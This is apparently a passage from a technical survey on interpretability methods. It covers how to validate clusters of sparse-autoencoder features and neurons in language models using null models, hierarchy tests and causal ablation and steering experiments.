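| | Seven groups with 36 links inside each | 2,990 |
| Ring of 30 five-node cliques | One group | 2,140 |
| | 15 pairs of cliques | 1,410 |
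| | 30 separate cliques | 1,030 |
| Circle of 300 nodes | One group | 6,350 |
| | 20 groups of 15 neighbors | 4,470 |

In the random graph, the seven groups save about 390 bits on the links but take about 560 bits to state, so a single group gives a shorter description. This holds for nearly all random graphs, whatever the partition, because there are too few short descriptions for most graphs to have one. At most about one random graph in a thousand can have a description that is 10 bits shorter than the one without groups. An inferential method can therefore return a single group, which modularity maximization almost never does. In the ring, the same rule correctly gives the separate cliques, whereas modularity maximization at γ = 1 merges them into pairs.

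Versions with a separate density for every pair of groups are more flexible but need more numbers, such as 465 densities for 30 groups. The penalty for these extra numbers can lead the method to merge clear groups, as in Riolo and Newman's ring of 20 cliques.

The main objection is that a block model also assumes a form of structure. The circle has no gaps, yet dividing it into 20 groups saves almost 1,900 bits because neighbors share links. The model can represent that only with groups. Moving every boundary by one node gives an equally short description. A better description would list the order of the nodes around the circle, which takes about 2,000 bits and determines every link. A researcher using minimum description length would select it only if they had included circles among the candidates.

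Block models also assume that each link is independent of the others once the groups are known. A graph of feature correlations breaks this assumption because it has many triangles, so a block model may find more groups than the features justify.

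## Whether finer groups nest inside coarser ones

Groups of different sizes form a hierarchy only if the small ones lie inside the large ones. Evidence that each group is real doesn't show that they nest this way. A dictionary could have a clear coffee group at a fine resolution and a clear drinks group at a coarse one, while the coffee features were split at the coarse level among drinks, farming and kitchenware.

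### Why algorithms return a tree for any data

Hierarchical clustering usually starts with each feature in its own group, merges the two most similar groups, and repeats this until one group is left. Because each merger joins whole groups, every earlier group lies inside a later one, and the mergers form a tree, called a dendrogram. The procedure produces a tree whether or not the underlying system is hierarchical, as Sales-Pardo, Guimerà and colleagues (2007) point out in *Extracting the hierarchical organization of complex systems*. They also note that no sound general rule determines which heights in the tree count as levels.

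Louvain has the same problem. Its rounds nest because each one merges the groups from the round before, yet people sometimes present them as levels of organization. In the ring of 30 cliques at γ = 1, the cliques nest perfectly inside the pairs that Louvain forms next, even though the pairs are an artifact of the resolution limit.

Sales-Pardo and colleagues propose a stricter procedure. They collect many partitions that no single move, merger or split would improve, and compare their average modularity with that of rewired networks. If the real network scores significantly higher, they divide it into groups and repeat the test inside each group, stopping when no group passes. They tried this on artificial networks of 640 nodes, with groups of 10 inside groups of 40 inside groups of 160. The procedure found the right number of levels, and it added a false one in only 1 to 3% of cases. The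 partition with the highest modularity consisted of the groups of 40, so maximizing modularity would have missed the top level.

This procedure looks for small groups only inside large ones, so it can't find small groups that span more than one large group. It also counts as a level any structure that rewiring destroys, including a circle without gaps. Schaub and Peel (2020), in *Hierarchical community structure in networks*, base their definition of a valid hierarchy on partitions in which all nodes in a group have, on average, the same number of links to any given other group. Without a condition like this, any merger of small groups would qualify as a higher level.

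### A test for nesting

A direct test clusters the same features twice, independently:

1. Cluster at a high γ to get fine groups, and separately at a low γ to get coarse groups. Neither run may start from the other's result.
2. For each fine group $F$, find the coarse group $C$ that contains most of it, and record the share $\max_C |F \cap C| / |F|$.
3. Average the shares, weighting each fine group by its size. Perfect nesting gives 1.
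4. Do the same with randomized data.

Take the twelve month features, each of which tends to fire with its neighbors in the calendar. Suppose that the coarse run returns February to July and August to January, while the fine run returns quarters:

| Fine group | In February–July | In August–January | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| April–June | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| July–September | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
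| October–December | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The average of 0.83 is weak evidence of nesting, because shuffling the months among the coarse groups still gives an average of 0.73. The shuffled average is this high because when three features are divided between two groups, at least two always end up together. Of the 924 possible shuffles, 24% score 0.83 or more, but only 0.6% nest perfectly. A very large coarse group also inflates the score, since a group with 90% of all features will contain about 90% of any fine group by chance.

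With more features, shuffled labels are too weak a baseline. Suppose 1,000 features lie around a circle without gaps, and we cut it into 100 fine groups of 10 and, separately, into 5 equal coarse groups. The coarse groups have five boundaries, so at most five fine groups can straddle one. The average share of a fine group that falls in its main coarse group is therefore at least 0.975, compared with less than 0.4 for shuffled labels. The circle has no levels, but the two partitions nearly nest because both keep neighbors together.

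A researcher can detect this by repeating both runs with new clustering seeds. On the circle, the coarse boundaries move, so fine groups that share a coarse group in one run often belong to different ones in the next. In a real hierarchy, the same fine groups should stay together. The researcher should also repeat the whole procedure on rewired graphs or shuffled activations, clustering each copy independently at both resolutions.

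### Trees built in by training

Most work on hierarchy in SAEs concerns individual features rather than groups. A broad "parent" feature should fire whenever one of its narrower "children" does. Feature splitting and absorption disrupt this pattern, so several teams have changed how SAEs are trained to encourage or enforce it.

Matryoshka SAEs impose the least. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B contains four smaller ones, made up of its first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 features. Training adds up the reconstruction errors of all five:

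$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features alone. The early features have to reconstruct the input without the later ones, so they tend to become broad. This orders the features from broad to narrow, but it doesn't assign narrow features to broader parents.

The absorption test used features for a word's first letter. With about 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of similar design. Its reconstruction explained slightly less of the variance, 70% instead of 72%. On artificial data built from a known tree, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the parents and children, while the ordinary SAE's parents didn't fire whenever a child did. This shows that the method can find a tree when one exists, but the experiment didn't include data without one.

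Some of the broad features may be mixtures. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few features blends correlated concepts, because representing two imperfectly gives a lower error than representing one well. In one example, a parent concept occurs alone in 30% of samples and together with its child in 10%. If the SAE has only one feature, the best direction for it is about 17° away from the parent, toward the child. The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, so they blend concepts more. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features in every run.

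*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduces a hierarchical SAE, which builds in nesting by attaching a small SAE with 16 or 64 child features to each feature of a top-level SAE. A child can fire only if its parent does, and each parent can have only one active child at a time. On Gemma 2-2B, this design improved reconstruction, reduced absorption and made the active features more alike across translations of a sentence. Among the eight strongest features for English and the eight for French, an average of 8.4 out of 16 appeared in only one language, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE.

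Muchane and colleagues conclude that their SAE learns a semantic hierarchy, but their evidence is mostly examples, such as a "marriage" parent feature with child features for divorce and engagement. The better reconstruction shows that the additional features are useful, but not that the model relates them as parents and children.

In the Tree SAE, the hierarchy can have several levels, and parents can gain or lose children during training. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) also shows why firing patterns alone are weak evidence that one feature is the parent of another. One feature in the paper's GPT-2 dictionary fired on 20% of tokens without any recognizable meaning, and many unrelated features fired only when it did. Another feature responded to time words such as "today" and "morning" but also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a feature for those two words counted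 as its child by firing patterns.

They therefore add a second condition, based on directions. They train a simple classifier to detect when the child fires and take its direction $d^*$ as the child's true concept. The pair's score is

$$\min(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}})$$

which is high only if both features point toward that concept. By this measure and the firing pattern together, Tree SAEs contained many more valid pairs than Matryoshka or ordinary SAEs. However, their training encourages both properties. The shape of the tree also depends partly on the training procedure. Every so often, the algorithm moves children that no longer fire to parents with a high accumulated reconstruction error. A parent can therefore have many children because it fires often or reconstructs badly, whether or not the model divides that concept finely.

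If training prevents a child feature from firing without its parent, the fact that it never does is no evidence about the model, because the same would be true of an SAE trained on random numbers. Stronger evidence would be a property that training didn't enforce and that differs clearly when the same kind of SAE is trained on a model with random weights.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) offers several such properties. For example, a parent should usually have at least one active child, siblings should resemble each other, and the parent should fire more strongly when its children do. The last requirement detects a soft form of absorption, in which the child gradually weakens the parent without silencing it. The paper tests several types of SAE on visual data and finds a basis for sensible hierarchies, but both forms of absorption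 systematically damage them.

### Does splitting count against a hierarchy in the model?

Feature splitting is poor evidence that the model lacks general concepts, because Dorrell's June 2026 proof implies that an optimal dictionary would split or absorb a "dog" feature even if the model represented dogs in general.

The sparsity penalty can cause splitting even when the model has a hierarchy. Suppose the model represents a labrador as the sum of a "dog" direction and a "labrador" direction, both of length 1 and at right angles. An SAE with both features reconstructs this with strengths of 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favors the combined feature, and "dog" stops firing on labradors. A model that stored each breed separately would also produce a feature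 per breed, so splitting is weak evidence about which kind of model we have.

Dorrell checked the theory on an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features when the text resembled the training data. Violations did appear on French Wikipedia and on code, and they tended to be hierarchical. For example, a feature for French loan words, which are rare in English, fired on much of the French text. It fired every time a certain grammatical feature did. So whether a dictionary contains parent-child pairs can depend on the text run through it. The proof assumes a penalty on feature strength, and its conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient.

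TopK SAEs limit the number of active features instead of their strength, which changes the argument. A text about a labrador uses two of the allowed active features if "dog" and "labrador" are separate, and one if they are combined. If the limit is high enough, there is no need to combine them. In their October 2026 study of atomic features, Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a large enough dictionary with the right limit will contain a feature for a parent such as "dog" and one for each of its children, and that each will fire when it should.

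Their experiments on an embedding model show a parent disappearing and coming back. They looked for the feature that best detects words beginning with "a", and measured how often it fired on words with particular second letters:

| Features in dictionary | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

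In the dictionary of 2,048, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" covered most of these words instead. But the first two dictionaries allowed 32 active features per text, while the largest allowed 128. When the researchers allowed 128 at every size they compared, the splitting effect disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from limiting active features too tightly. The matched comparison included dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 features but not 2,048, so it didn't repeat the most striking row of the table. It still supports Dorrell's main point in a different way, because changing the SAE's settings was enough to restore the parent.

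### Parent-child pairs without an imposed tree

Peng and colleagues also searched their largest dictionary for parents and children, which is better evidence than an imposed tree because the training had not required any. They counted firings across about 90 million texts and kept a pair if it met these main conditions:

- The parent fired on at least 70% of the child's texts, after an allowance for sampling error.
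- The child fired on at most half of the parent's texts.
- The parent fired at least five times as often on the child's texts as on all texts.

Removing links that skipped a generation left 114,762 pairs among 131,072 features. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns.

The researchers report no null model, but features that fired independently would almost never meet these conditions. The third condition excludes very common parents, because a feature that fires on more than 20% of texts can't fire five times as often on any subset. This result is compatible with the lack of violations in GPT-2, since the conditions allow a child to fire without its parent up to 30% of the time and the SAE has no penalty on strength.

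The pairs don't form a tree, however, because a feature can have several parents. A hash browns feature could belong under both potatoes and breakfast, but a partition would place it under only one. The number of pairs also depends on the cutoffs, and the researchers picked the published food and music examples because they were easy to interpret. More fundamentally, the models in this study turn a whole text into one vector. A text about hash browns is also about food, so separate detectors for the two topics would produce the same pair even if nothing in the model connected them.

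*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that the vectors for a parent and a child concept in a model's activations, such as mammal and dog, have an average cosine similarity of about 0.72. The difference between the two vectors is approximately at right angles to the parent vector. This pattern holds at every layer, and it is what we would expect if the model represented a dog as a mammal plus something more specific.

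But Nava and Wyart found approximately the same right angles in their co-occurrence vectors, without any language model. The pattern also may not generalize beyond animals. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) applied a similar test to mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. If the pattern had held, the cosine similarity between the parent and the difference would have been 0, but it was about −0.67, compared with −0.70 for unrelated concepts. The vectors also predicted which concept contained which no better than chance. The animal and mathematics results come from different concepts and models, so they don't directly contradict each other.

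The evidence makes it likely that broad and narrow concepts coexist in a model's activations, and that much of the splitting in dictionaries comes from SAE training. The evidence that the model uses the relation between broad and narrow concepts is weaker. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes being able to read off or change a concept's parent from the stronger requirement that such a change fit the rest of the hierarchy. For example, if someone edits a model's activations so that it treats a labrador as a cat, the model should also expect the animal to meow and still treat it as a mammal.

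## Whether acting on a group changes behavior as predicted

Reclustering shows how much a group depends on the researcher's choices, but not whether the model uses the group. A biased procedure can return the same arbitrary groups every time. The effect of switching a group off depends on what its members contribute to the model's output, which the clustering algorithm doesn't influence.

The test is strongest when the group's label leads to a specific prediction in advance. For example, if a group supposedly promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an", removing it should make the model more likely to follow "an" with a word such as "crucial", and should have little effect elsewhere. Many wrong labels would fail this test, whereas showing that a group is stable rules out almost none.

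### Necessity and sufficiency

A group is *necessary* for a behavior if switching it off disrupts the behavior. It is *sufficient* if the behavior survives when the researcher keeps the group and switches off the other components. Neither property implies the other. Features for Dallas may be necessary for the answer "Austin", but they aren't sufficient, because the model also needs features for "capital". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that a sufficient pathway may be unnecessary because the model has alternatives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example with two parallel pathways that can each produce the behavior, so each passes a test of sufficiency but neither is necessary.

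Results also depend on what replaces the removed activity. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) describes two common methods. One sets the activity to zero, and the other substitutes activity from a similar prompt, such as one with the year 1973 changed to 1901. The substitution removes one piece of information and disturbs the rest of the computation less than zeroing does.

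Shi and colleagues also tested how well known circuits, which are subnetworks said to carry out a particular task, meet strict versions of these standards. A circuit should perform as well as the whole model, removing it should eliminate all information about the task, and it should contain no unneeded links. Two circuits that researchers built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed one and two passed none, although all four did far better than random subnetworks. Researchers found each of these four by studying a single task closely, so it would be surprising if groups from a general clustering procedure did better.

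### Testing neuron groups on millions of prompts

Shilov and colleagues carried out causal tests of thousands of clustered groups. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they estimated how strongly each neuron influenced the model's top prediction $\hat y$:

$$a_j = \left|\, h_j\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

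Here $h_j$ is the neuron's activation. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer and linked neurons that appeared together on these lists more often than they would by chance. They then ran Leiden with the constant Potts model, whose γ doesn't depend on the size of the graph, and tested the resulting groups on another 10 million prompts.

The tests measure how far an intervention moves the model's predictions. If $p$ gives the original probabilities of the next token and $q$ those after the intervention, the KL divergence is

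$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of one token, a divergence of 0.7 means that the token's probability has fallen to about 50%, and 0.2 means that it is still about 82%. A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests on the same set of layers:

- **Necessity:** switching off the group's neurons gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
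- **Layer necessity:** switching off nearly all the neurons in those layers also gives at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** switching off nearly all of them except the group gives at most 0.2.

Layer necessity matters because any group would look sufficient in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction. "Nearly all" means that the last two tests leave a few "always on" neurons untouched, each of which ranks among the most influential for more than 20% of prompts. All three tests leave the attention heads active.

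The group for "an" passes convincingly. Shilov and colleagues drew 8,000 random prompts that end in "an" and intervened in the six layers that contain the group's six neurons:

| Neurons switched off in the six layers | Median divergence |
|---|---|
| The six in the group | 4.99 |
| All except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the group and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

These layers contain 86,016 neurons, but ten of them account for nearly all of the layers' contribution to this prediction. The group is also specific, since 99.7% of the 20,339 held-out prompts on which the full group passed end in "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", removing the group changes the top prediction from "essential" to "crucial". The model still completes some fixed phrases after the removal, such as "to give you an example", presumably because other parts of it can complete them.

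At least one group passes for 10.3% of held-out prompts. A prompt counts if a group accounts for the contribution of just one of the model's 32 layers, so this doesn't mean that the groups explain a tenth of the model's behavior. The share is 8.7% if one group has to account for at least four layers, and 3.3% if it has to account for at least twelve.

Most of the groups also do something narrow. A language model classified 42.3% of the groups at one resolution as completing common phrases and 19.5% as suppressing a particular word, but only 3.7% as retrieving or computing something. None of the named categories covers broad behavior such as refusing a request or flattering the user. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the classification may be inaccurate, but the study provides much stronger evidence for groups that produce small linguistic habits than for groups that produce what people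 usually call behaviors.

### How well shuffled groups do

With thousands of groups and many possible sets of layers, some group might pass on a prompt by luck. To estimate how often, Shilov and colleagues did a separate, smaller run with one million prompts. They took the groups that explained at least one prompt and shuffled neurons between them within each layer, which preserved the groups' sizes and layers and how often each neuron appeared. The original groups covered 9.94% of prompts, and the shuffled groups covered 2.91%.

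So shuffled groups achieve almost 30% of the original coverage. This is partly because every neuron in a shuffled group comes from a group that worked, which makes the comparison strict. Some neurons also have large effects on their own. In a group that copies words from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, and a shuffled group that contains such a neuron may pass because of it. The difference of seven percentage points is therefore a better measure of what the grouping contributes than the full 9.94%.

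The same run also tested other ways of choosing the influential neurons. Choosing them by gradient alone gave a coverage of 6.31%. Choosing them by activation strength alone gave between 2.5% and 2.8%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. This raises some doubt about studies that group SAE features by co-activation alone, but the comparison is imperfect. The shuffled groups contained neurons already known to matter, while the neurons chosen by activation may have been unimportant however they were grouped.

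### Different resolutions find different working groups

Shilov and colleagues clustered the full graph at 14 values of γ, from 0.25 to 2,048, and looked for the combinations that covered the most held-out prompts:

| Values of γ | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| 256 | 5.74% |
| 128, 512 | 8.13% |
| 128, 256, 512 | 9.03% |
| 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 9.66% |
| 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.13% |
| 32, 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 | 10.28% |
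| All 14 | 10.37% |

The best pair, γ = 128 and γ = 512, doesn't include the best single value. Since neither covers more than 5.74% of prompts alone, each must cover at least 2.39% of all prompts that the other misses. Using only γ = 256 would lose 44% of the prompts that the six values cover together.

One explanation is that mechanisms differ in size and so become visible at different resolutions. Another is that the same mechanism can be divided in several ways, which work on different prompts. Coverage can't distinguish these explanations, because it counts prompts and doesn't measure how much the successful groups overlap. In either case, no single partition from this study is a list of the model's mechanisms. For example, 5,281 groups explained at least ten held-out prompts at γ = 256, but that number depends on γ.

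Clustering choices are less of a problem for individual groups. Whether the six neurons pass the tests after "an" depends on the model, the prompts and the thresholds, but not on how researchers found them. They would still pass if another value of the resolution γ had not returned them as a group. The resolution determines which candidate groups a researcher can test.

Shilov and colleagues report that their method is "sensitive to the data used to construct the graph" and to the resolution. It can miss a mechanism if too few prompts use it, and they added prompts in several human and programming languages partly to reduce this problem. They say that small groups may explain more of the model's behavior than their coverage indicates.

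Coverage also gives researchers a reason to prefer some resolutions over others. When Shilov and colleagues searched for the best six values of γ using only the prompts used to build the graph, they got the same six, which did equally well on new prompts. Coverage is a better basis for choosing γ than how clear the groups' labels are.

### Replacing one concept with another

Adding a concept to a prompt's computation is a more demanding test than removing one, because it is harder to produce a particular different answer than to spoil the original. Deng and colleagues tried this with their groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. When they asked about China's language, switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model answered "English". They could also replace the relation, for example by switching off the "language" features and amplifying the "capital city" features.

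| Questions about | New concept | New relation | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Forms of eight verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The percentages are how often the model gave the answer expected from amplifying the chosen groups. The results for countries are impressive, because an arbitrary disturbance would rarely make the model answer a question about China with the correct answer for Nigeria.

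But Deng and colleagues selected or merged groups from the clustering before the final tests. For countries, they selected groups whose removal changed the answers in the expected way, so their effect is unsurprising. For translations and verbs, a single group wasn't enough, so they merged several. They then tested the resulting sets on questions worded differently, which makes the test more independent. The experiment shows that the chosen features can control the answer, but it provides less evidence about whether connected components are the right way to group them.

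Much of the effect also came from single features. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature for each country or relation, the three success rates in the first row were still 83%, 83% and 75%. The other features therefore added 10 to 15 percentage points. Comparing the full groups with the top feature plus a few random ones would show whether this gain depends on the particular features that the clustering found.

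They also checked whether removing a group damaged other abilities. Removing groups for countries left accuracy at 100% on the verb questions and on other questions about countries, and at 93% on translations. Removing groups for verbs reduced accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%, so those groups were much less specific than their labels.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, compared similar swaps with random sets of features. They grouped features by written rules rather than a clustering algorithm. They tested each feature on a few short prompts and grouped features that responded in the same role to the same word into a supernode, such as one for Texas. They then tried to redirect Gemma-2-2B from one answer to another. The random sets had the same number of features in each layer as the swapped supernodes, drawn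 from outside all the relevant supernodes.

| Question | Pairs tested | Supernodes | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A pair counts as a success if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked at a suitable strength or, for the random sets, if any of three random draws did. The supernodes therefore had more attempts, but that can't explain a gap as wide as the one for state capitals. Birardi and Paulo also tried the features with the most influence on the output, regardless of their labels. These succeeded for only 4.2% of the pairs of states, so the supernodes didn't work merely because they contained influential features.

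In three of the four domains, the random sets suppressed the original answer more than the supernodes did. A researcher who only checked whether switching features off removed the correct answer might have concluded that the random sets were the better groups. An ablation is therefore much more informative if the researcher predicts what the model will do instead.

### Predicting what a model will learn

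Some groups are meant to predict behavior, not control it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla et al., June 2026) used feature groups to predict how Llama 3.1 8B would change when trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. If the features in a group fire more in the preferred responses, training should make them fire more in the model's own answers. The researchers made predictions from the data, then trained the model and compared its answers before and after.

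They did this with two pipelines. In the *feature-conditioned* pipeline, they started with a group of features and looked for the parts of the data where people prefer responses that express it. In the *prompt-conditioned* pipeline, they started with a kind of prompt and looked for what distinguishes the preferred responses to it.

| | Feature-conditioned | Prompt-conditioned |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 814 from Leiden | From k-means, separately for prompts and for differences between responses |
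| Features included | Those in Leiden groups of at least four | Those active in at least 200 examples, with further filters for responses |
| Score | How many more of the group's features pass a firing threshold in the preferred response | Average standardized difference in activity |
| Examples compared | Pairs with similar topics in their responses | Pairs whose prompts express the same concept |
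| R² between predicted and observed changes | 0.9 | 0.58 |

R² is the share of the variation in the observed changes that the predictions explain. The pipelines differ in clustering method, but also in the features they keep, how they score them and which examples they compare, so these values don't show that Leiden finds better groups than k-means. Bhalla and colleagues explain the results differently, saying that the prompt-conditioned pipeline often covers only about 0.1% of the data, which is too little to change the model noticeably.

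The R² of 0.9 is good evidence that the features track something training will change. One prediction was that training would affect refusals, and the trained model scored worse on safety and complied with an unsafe request that the earlier model had refused. But a high R² doesn't show that the groups have the right members. If predicted and observed changes already correlate feature by feature, averaging the features in random groups of equal size shrinks the variance of both quantities and their covariance by the same factor, so the expected correlation stays about the same. The grouping has helped only if it predicts better than random groups of the same sizes.

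### When control groups pass too

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) ran the same four tests on groups of features and on null groups. The study's premise is that a model may track its uncertainty between a few possibilities as a position in a triangle. For example, the corners might stand for text in the first, second and third person, with mixed cases in between. Levinson clustered the feature directions of one layer of Gemma-2-9B and selected 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. For the null groups, Levinson divided the features at random into groups with the same distribution of sizes, and three of these passed the same selection.

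| Test | 13 real groups | 3 null groups |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the shape predicts the next token better than any single feature | 5 pass | None pass |
| Pushing the model toward a corner produces matching text | Scores of 0.118 to 0.419 for the 8 groups tested | Scores of 0.150 to 0.358 |
| Predictions differ more between corners than within one | All | All |
| A language model recognizes text from each corner | Partly | Partly |

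Only the prediction test separates real groups from null groups. (One caption mentions a null group that partly passes, but the reported values show no such group.) In the steering test, adding almost any strong direction to a model's activations changes the text it produces, and some of that text will match the description of a corner. Without null groups for comparison, a positive steering score might therefore look like causal proof.

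Levinson's central finding is that five real groups passed the test and no null groups did, but there were only three null groups. If five of the 16 groups had passed at random, there would be a 29% chance that all five were real. The null groups were also mostly larger, with 17, 47 and 51 features compared with 4 to 26 for the real groups. A larger group is more likely to contain a feature that predicts the next token well, which makes the test harder to pass. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, and more null groups, matched in size to the real ones, would make it much stronger.

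### Few members, extra members and rival groups

Even a large, specific effect doesn't show that the group has the right members. Suppose a group consists of nine inert features and the one feature, out of 16,384, that drives a behavior. A random set of ten would include that one feature only 0.06% of the time, so the group would have a larger effect than almost every random set of its size.

Random sets are still necessary to check whether removing any similar set would do the same damage. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), switching off nine selected features reduced a model's accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while switching off random sets of nine that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. This shows that the selected set matters for the task, though some of its features may not contribute.

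Removing members one at a time seems the obvious way to find out, but it can be misleading. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six "an" neurons on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers off except for the "always on" ones:

| Group members kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All but the two in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but the three in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
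| None | 4.56 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only the two in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only the two in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |

Removing any single neuron from the group has little effect on behavior. The neuron in layer 14 can produce most of the group's effect alone, but the others can compensate when it is removed. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose one feature raises a word's score by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing either changes the prediction, so both seem essential, but removing both changes nothing. For this reason, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes circuits in which removing any single component breaks the behavior from circuits in which removing *any subset* does. Only the stricter test detects the canceling pair, but it quickly becomes impractical. The group of 42 neurons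 for multiplication has about 4.4 trillion subsets, so researchers have to test a sample.

The effect of removing a single feature also depends on the type of dictionary. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, deleted features that each respond to a single token. On the same model, these features were important in dictionaries from two families but redundant in a third, where 96 to 98% of the time the token returned to nearly its original rank. So when removing a member of a group has no effect, the redundancy may come from the dictionary rather than the model.

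Groups can also contain unnecessary neurons. Adding a few dozen random neurons to the six for "an" would probably not stop the group from passing, because it would still contain the neurons that matter, and keeping more neurons on rarely hurts sufficiency. The main constraint on adding neurons is the limit of 128 per group, which Shilov and colleagues describe as arbitrary. Researchers can check for unnecessary neurons with a method that Shi and colleagues use on circuits. They add random links to a circuit, then compare the effect of removing each original link with the effect of removing a random one. Any original link that matters no more than a random one is unnecessary. In two of the circuits they examined, removing 20% of the links made little difference.

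Finally, several different groups can pass this test at once. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could examine every possible subnetwork. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many different subnetworks reproduced its output perfectly, and a single subnetwork could have several valid interpretations. Similarly, for the "an" group in a language model, different pairs of neurons can preserve most of the prediction.

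To test a group's boundaries, researchers therefore need to run the same interventions on groups from another resolution or algorithm and compare the results. If the rival groups do clearly worse, the original boundaries carry information about the model. If they do equally well, the effect is real, but the experiment can't determine which features belong together. Anyone claiming that the model uses exactly these features as a unit needs to know that, though Méloux and colleagues note that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control behavior.

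Birardi and Paulo's experiment on the Dallas question compared supernodes made by human annotators with supernodes made by automatic rules. The annotators had sorted 21 features into five supernodes, while the rules sorted 458 features into eight. The researchers tried to redirect the model to "Austin" from questions about 49 other states. Amplifying the human supernodes worked for 38 states, amplifying the automatic ones worked for 40, and amplifying random sets worked for none. The experiment supports labels such as "Texas" and "Austin", but it gives little reason to prefer either list of features.

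## A set of checks for claims about feature groups

Reclustering a graph with a new seed is much quicker than retraining a dictionary or running a careful set of ablations. A researcher testing a claim about a feature group can start with the quick checks and narrow the claim whenever part of the group fails one.

Most of the checks compare the group with its counterpart in other runs. Let $G$ be the original group. In run $r$, its counterpart $H_r$ is the group with the highest overlap $J_r$, measured by Jaccard similarity:

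$$J_r = \frac{|G\cap H_r|}{|G\cup H_r|}, \qquad m_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}[i \in H_r]$$

The membership rate $m_i$ is the share of the $R$ runs in which feature $i$ falls in the group's counterpart. It separates the core of a group from its doubtful members. The rate is also worth computing for features outside the group, because a feature that falls in the counterpart in 95% of runs probably belongs in the group.

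| Check | Compute for the group | Report | If the group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim | Nothing yet | Members, label, meaning of "real", and a prediction | No later result can count against a vague claim |
| New clustering seeds | Overlap and membership rates over many runs | Median and range of overlap, doubtful members | The search's random start determines the members |
| Resolution sweep | Range of γ over which the core stays together | That range, and what the group joins or splits into outside it | The group exists only at one chosen scale |
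| Other algorithms and similarity measures | Overlap with the best match under each | Every alternative tried, including failures | The claim must name the definition it depends on |
| Resampled texts | Membership rates after recomputing all similarities | Results for random halves and with each source left out | The group reflects the choice of texts |
| Null models | Density compared with the densest similar-sized groups in randomized copies | Difference, p-value and what each null keeps | Chance, firing rates or the text alone may explain the group |
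| New dictionary seeds | Correlation of summed activations with the best group in each new dictionary | The same figure for random groups | The claim holds for one dictionary only |
| Intervention | Predicted effect and side effects | The same for random sets, the top feature alone and rival groups | The label, the members or the causal claim is wrong |

Someone who wants a readable map of one dictionary can stop after resampling the texts, but a "behavior-level" claim needs all eight checks. Shilov and colleagues' tests of neuron groups are a good example to follow for the interventions.

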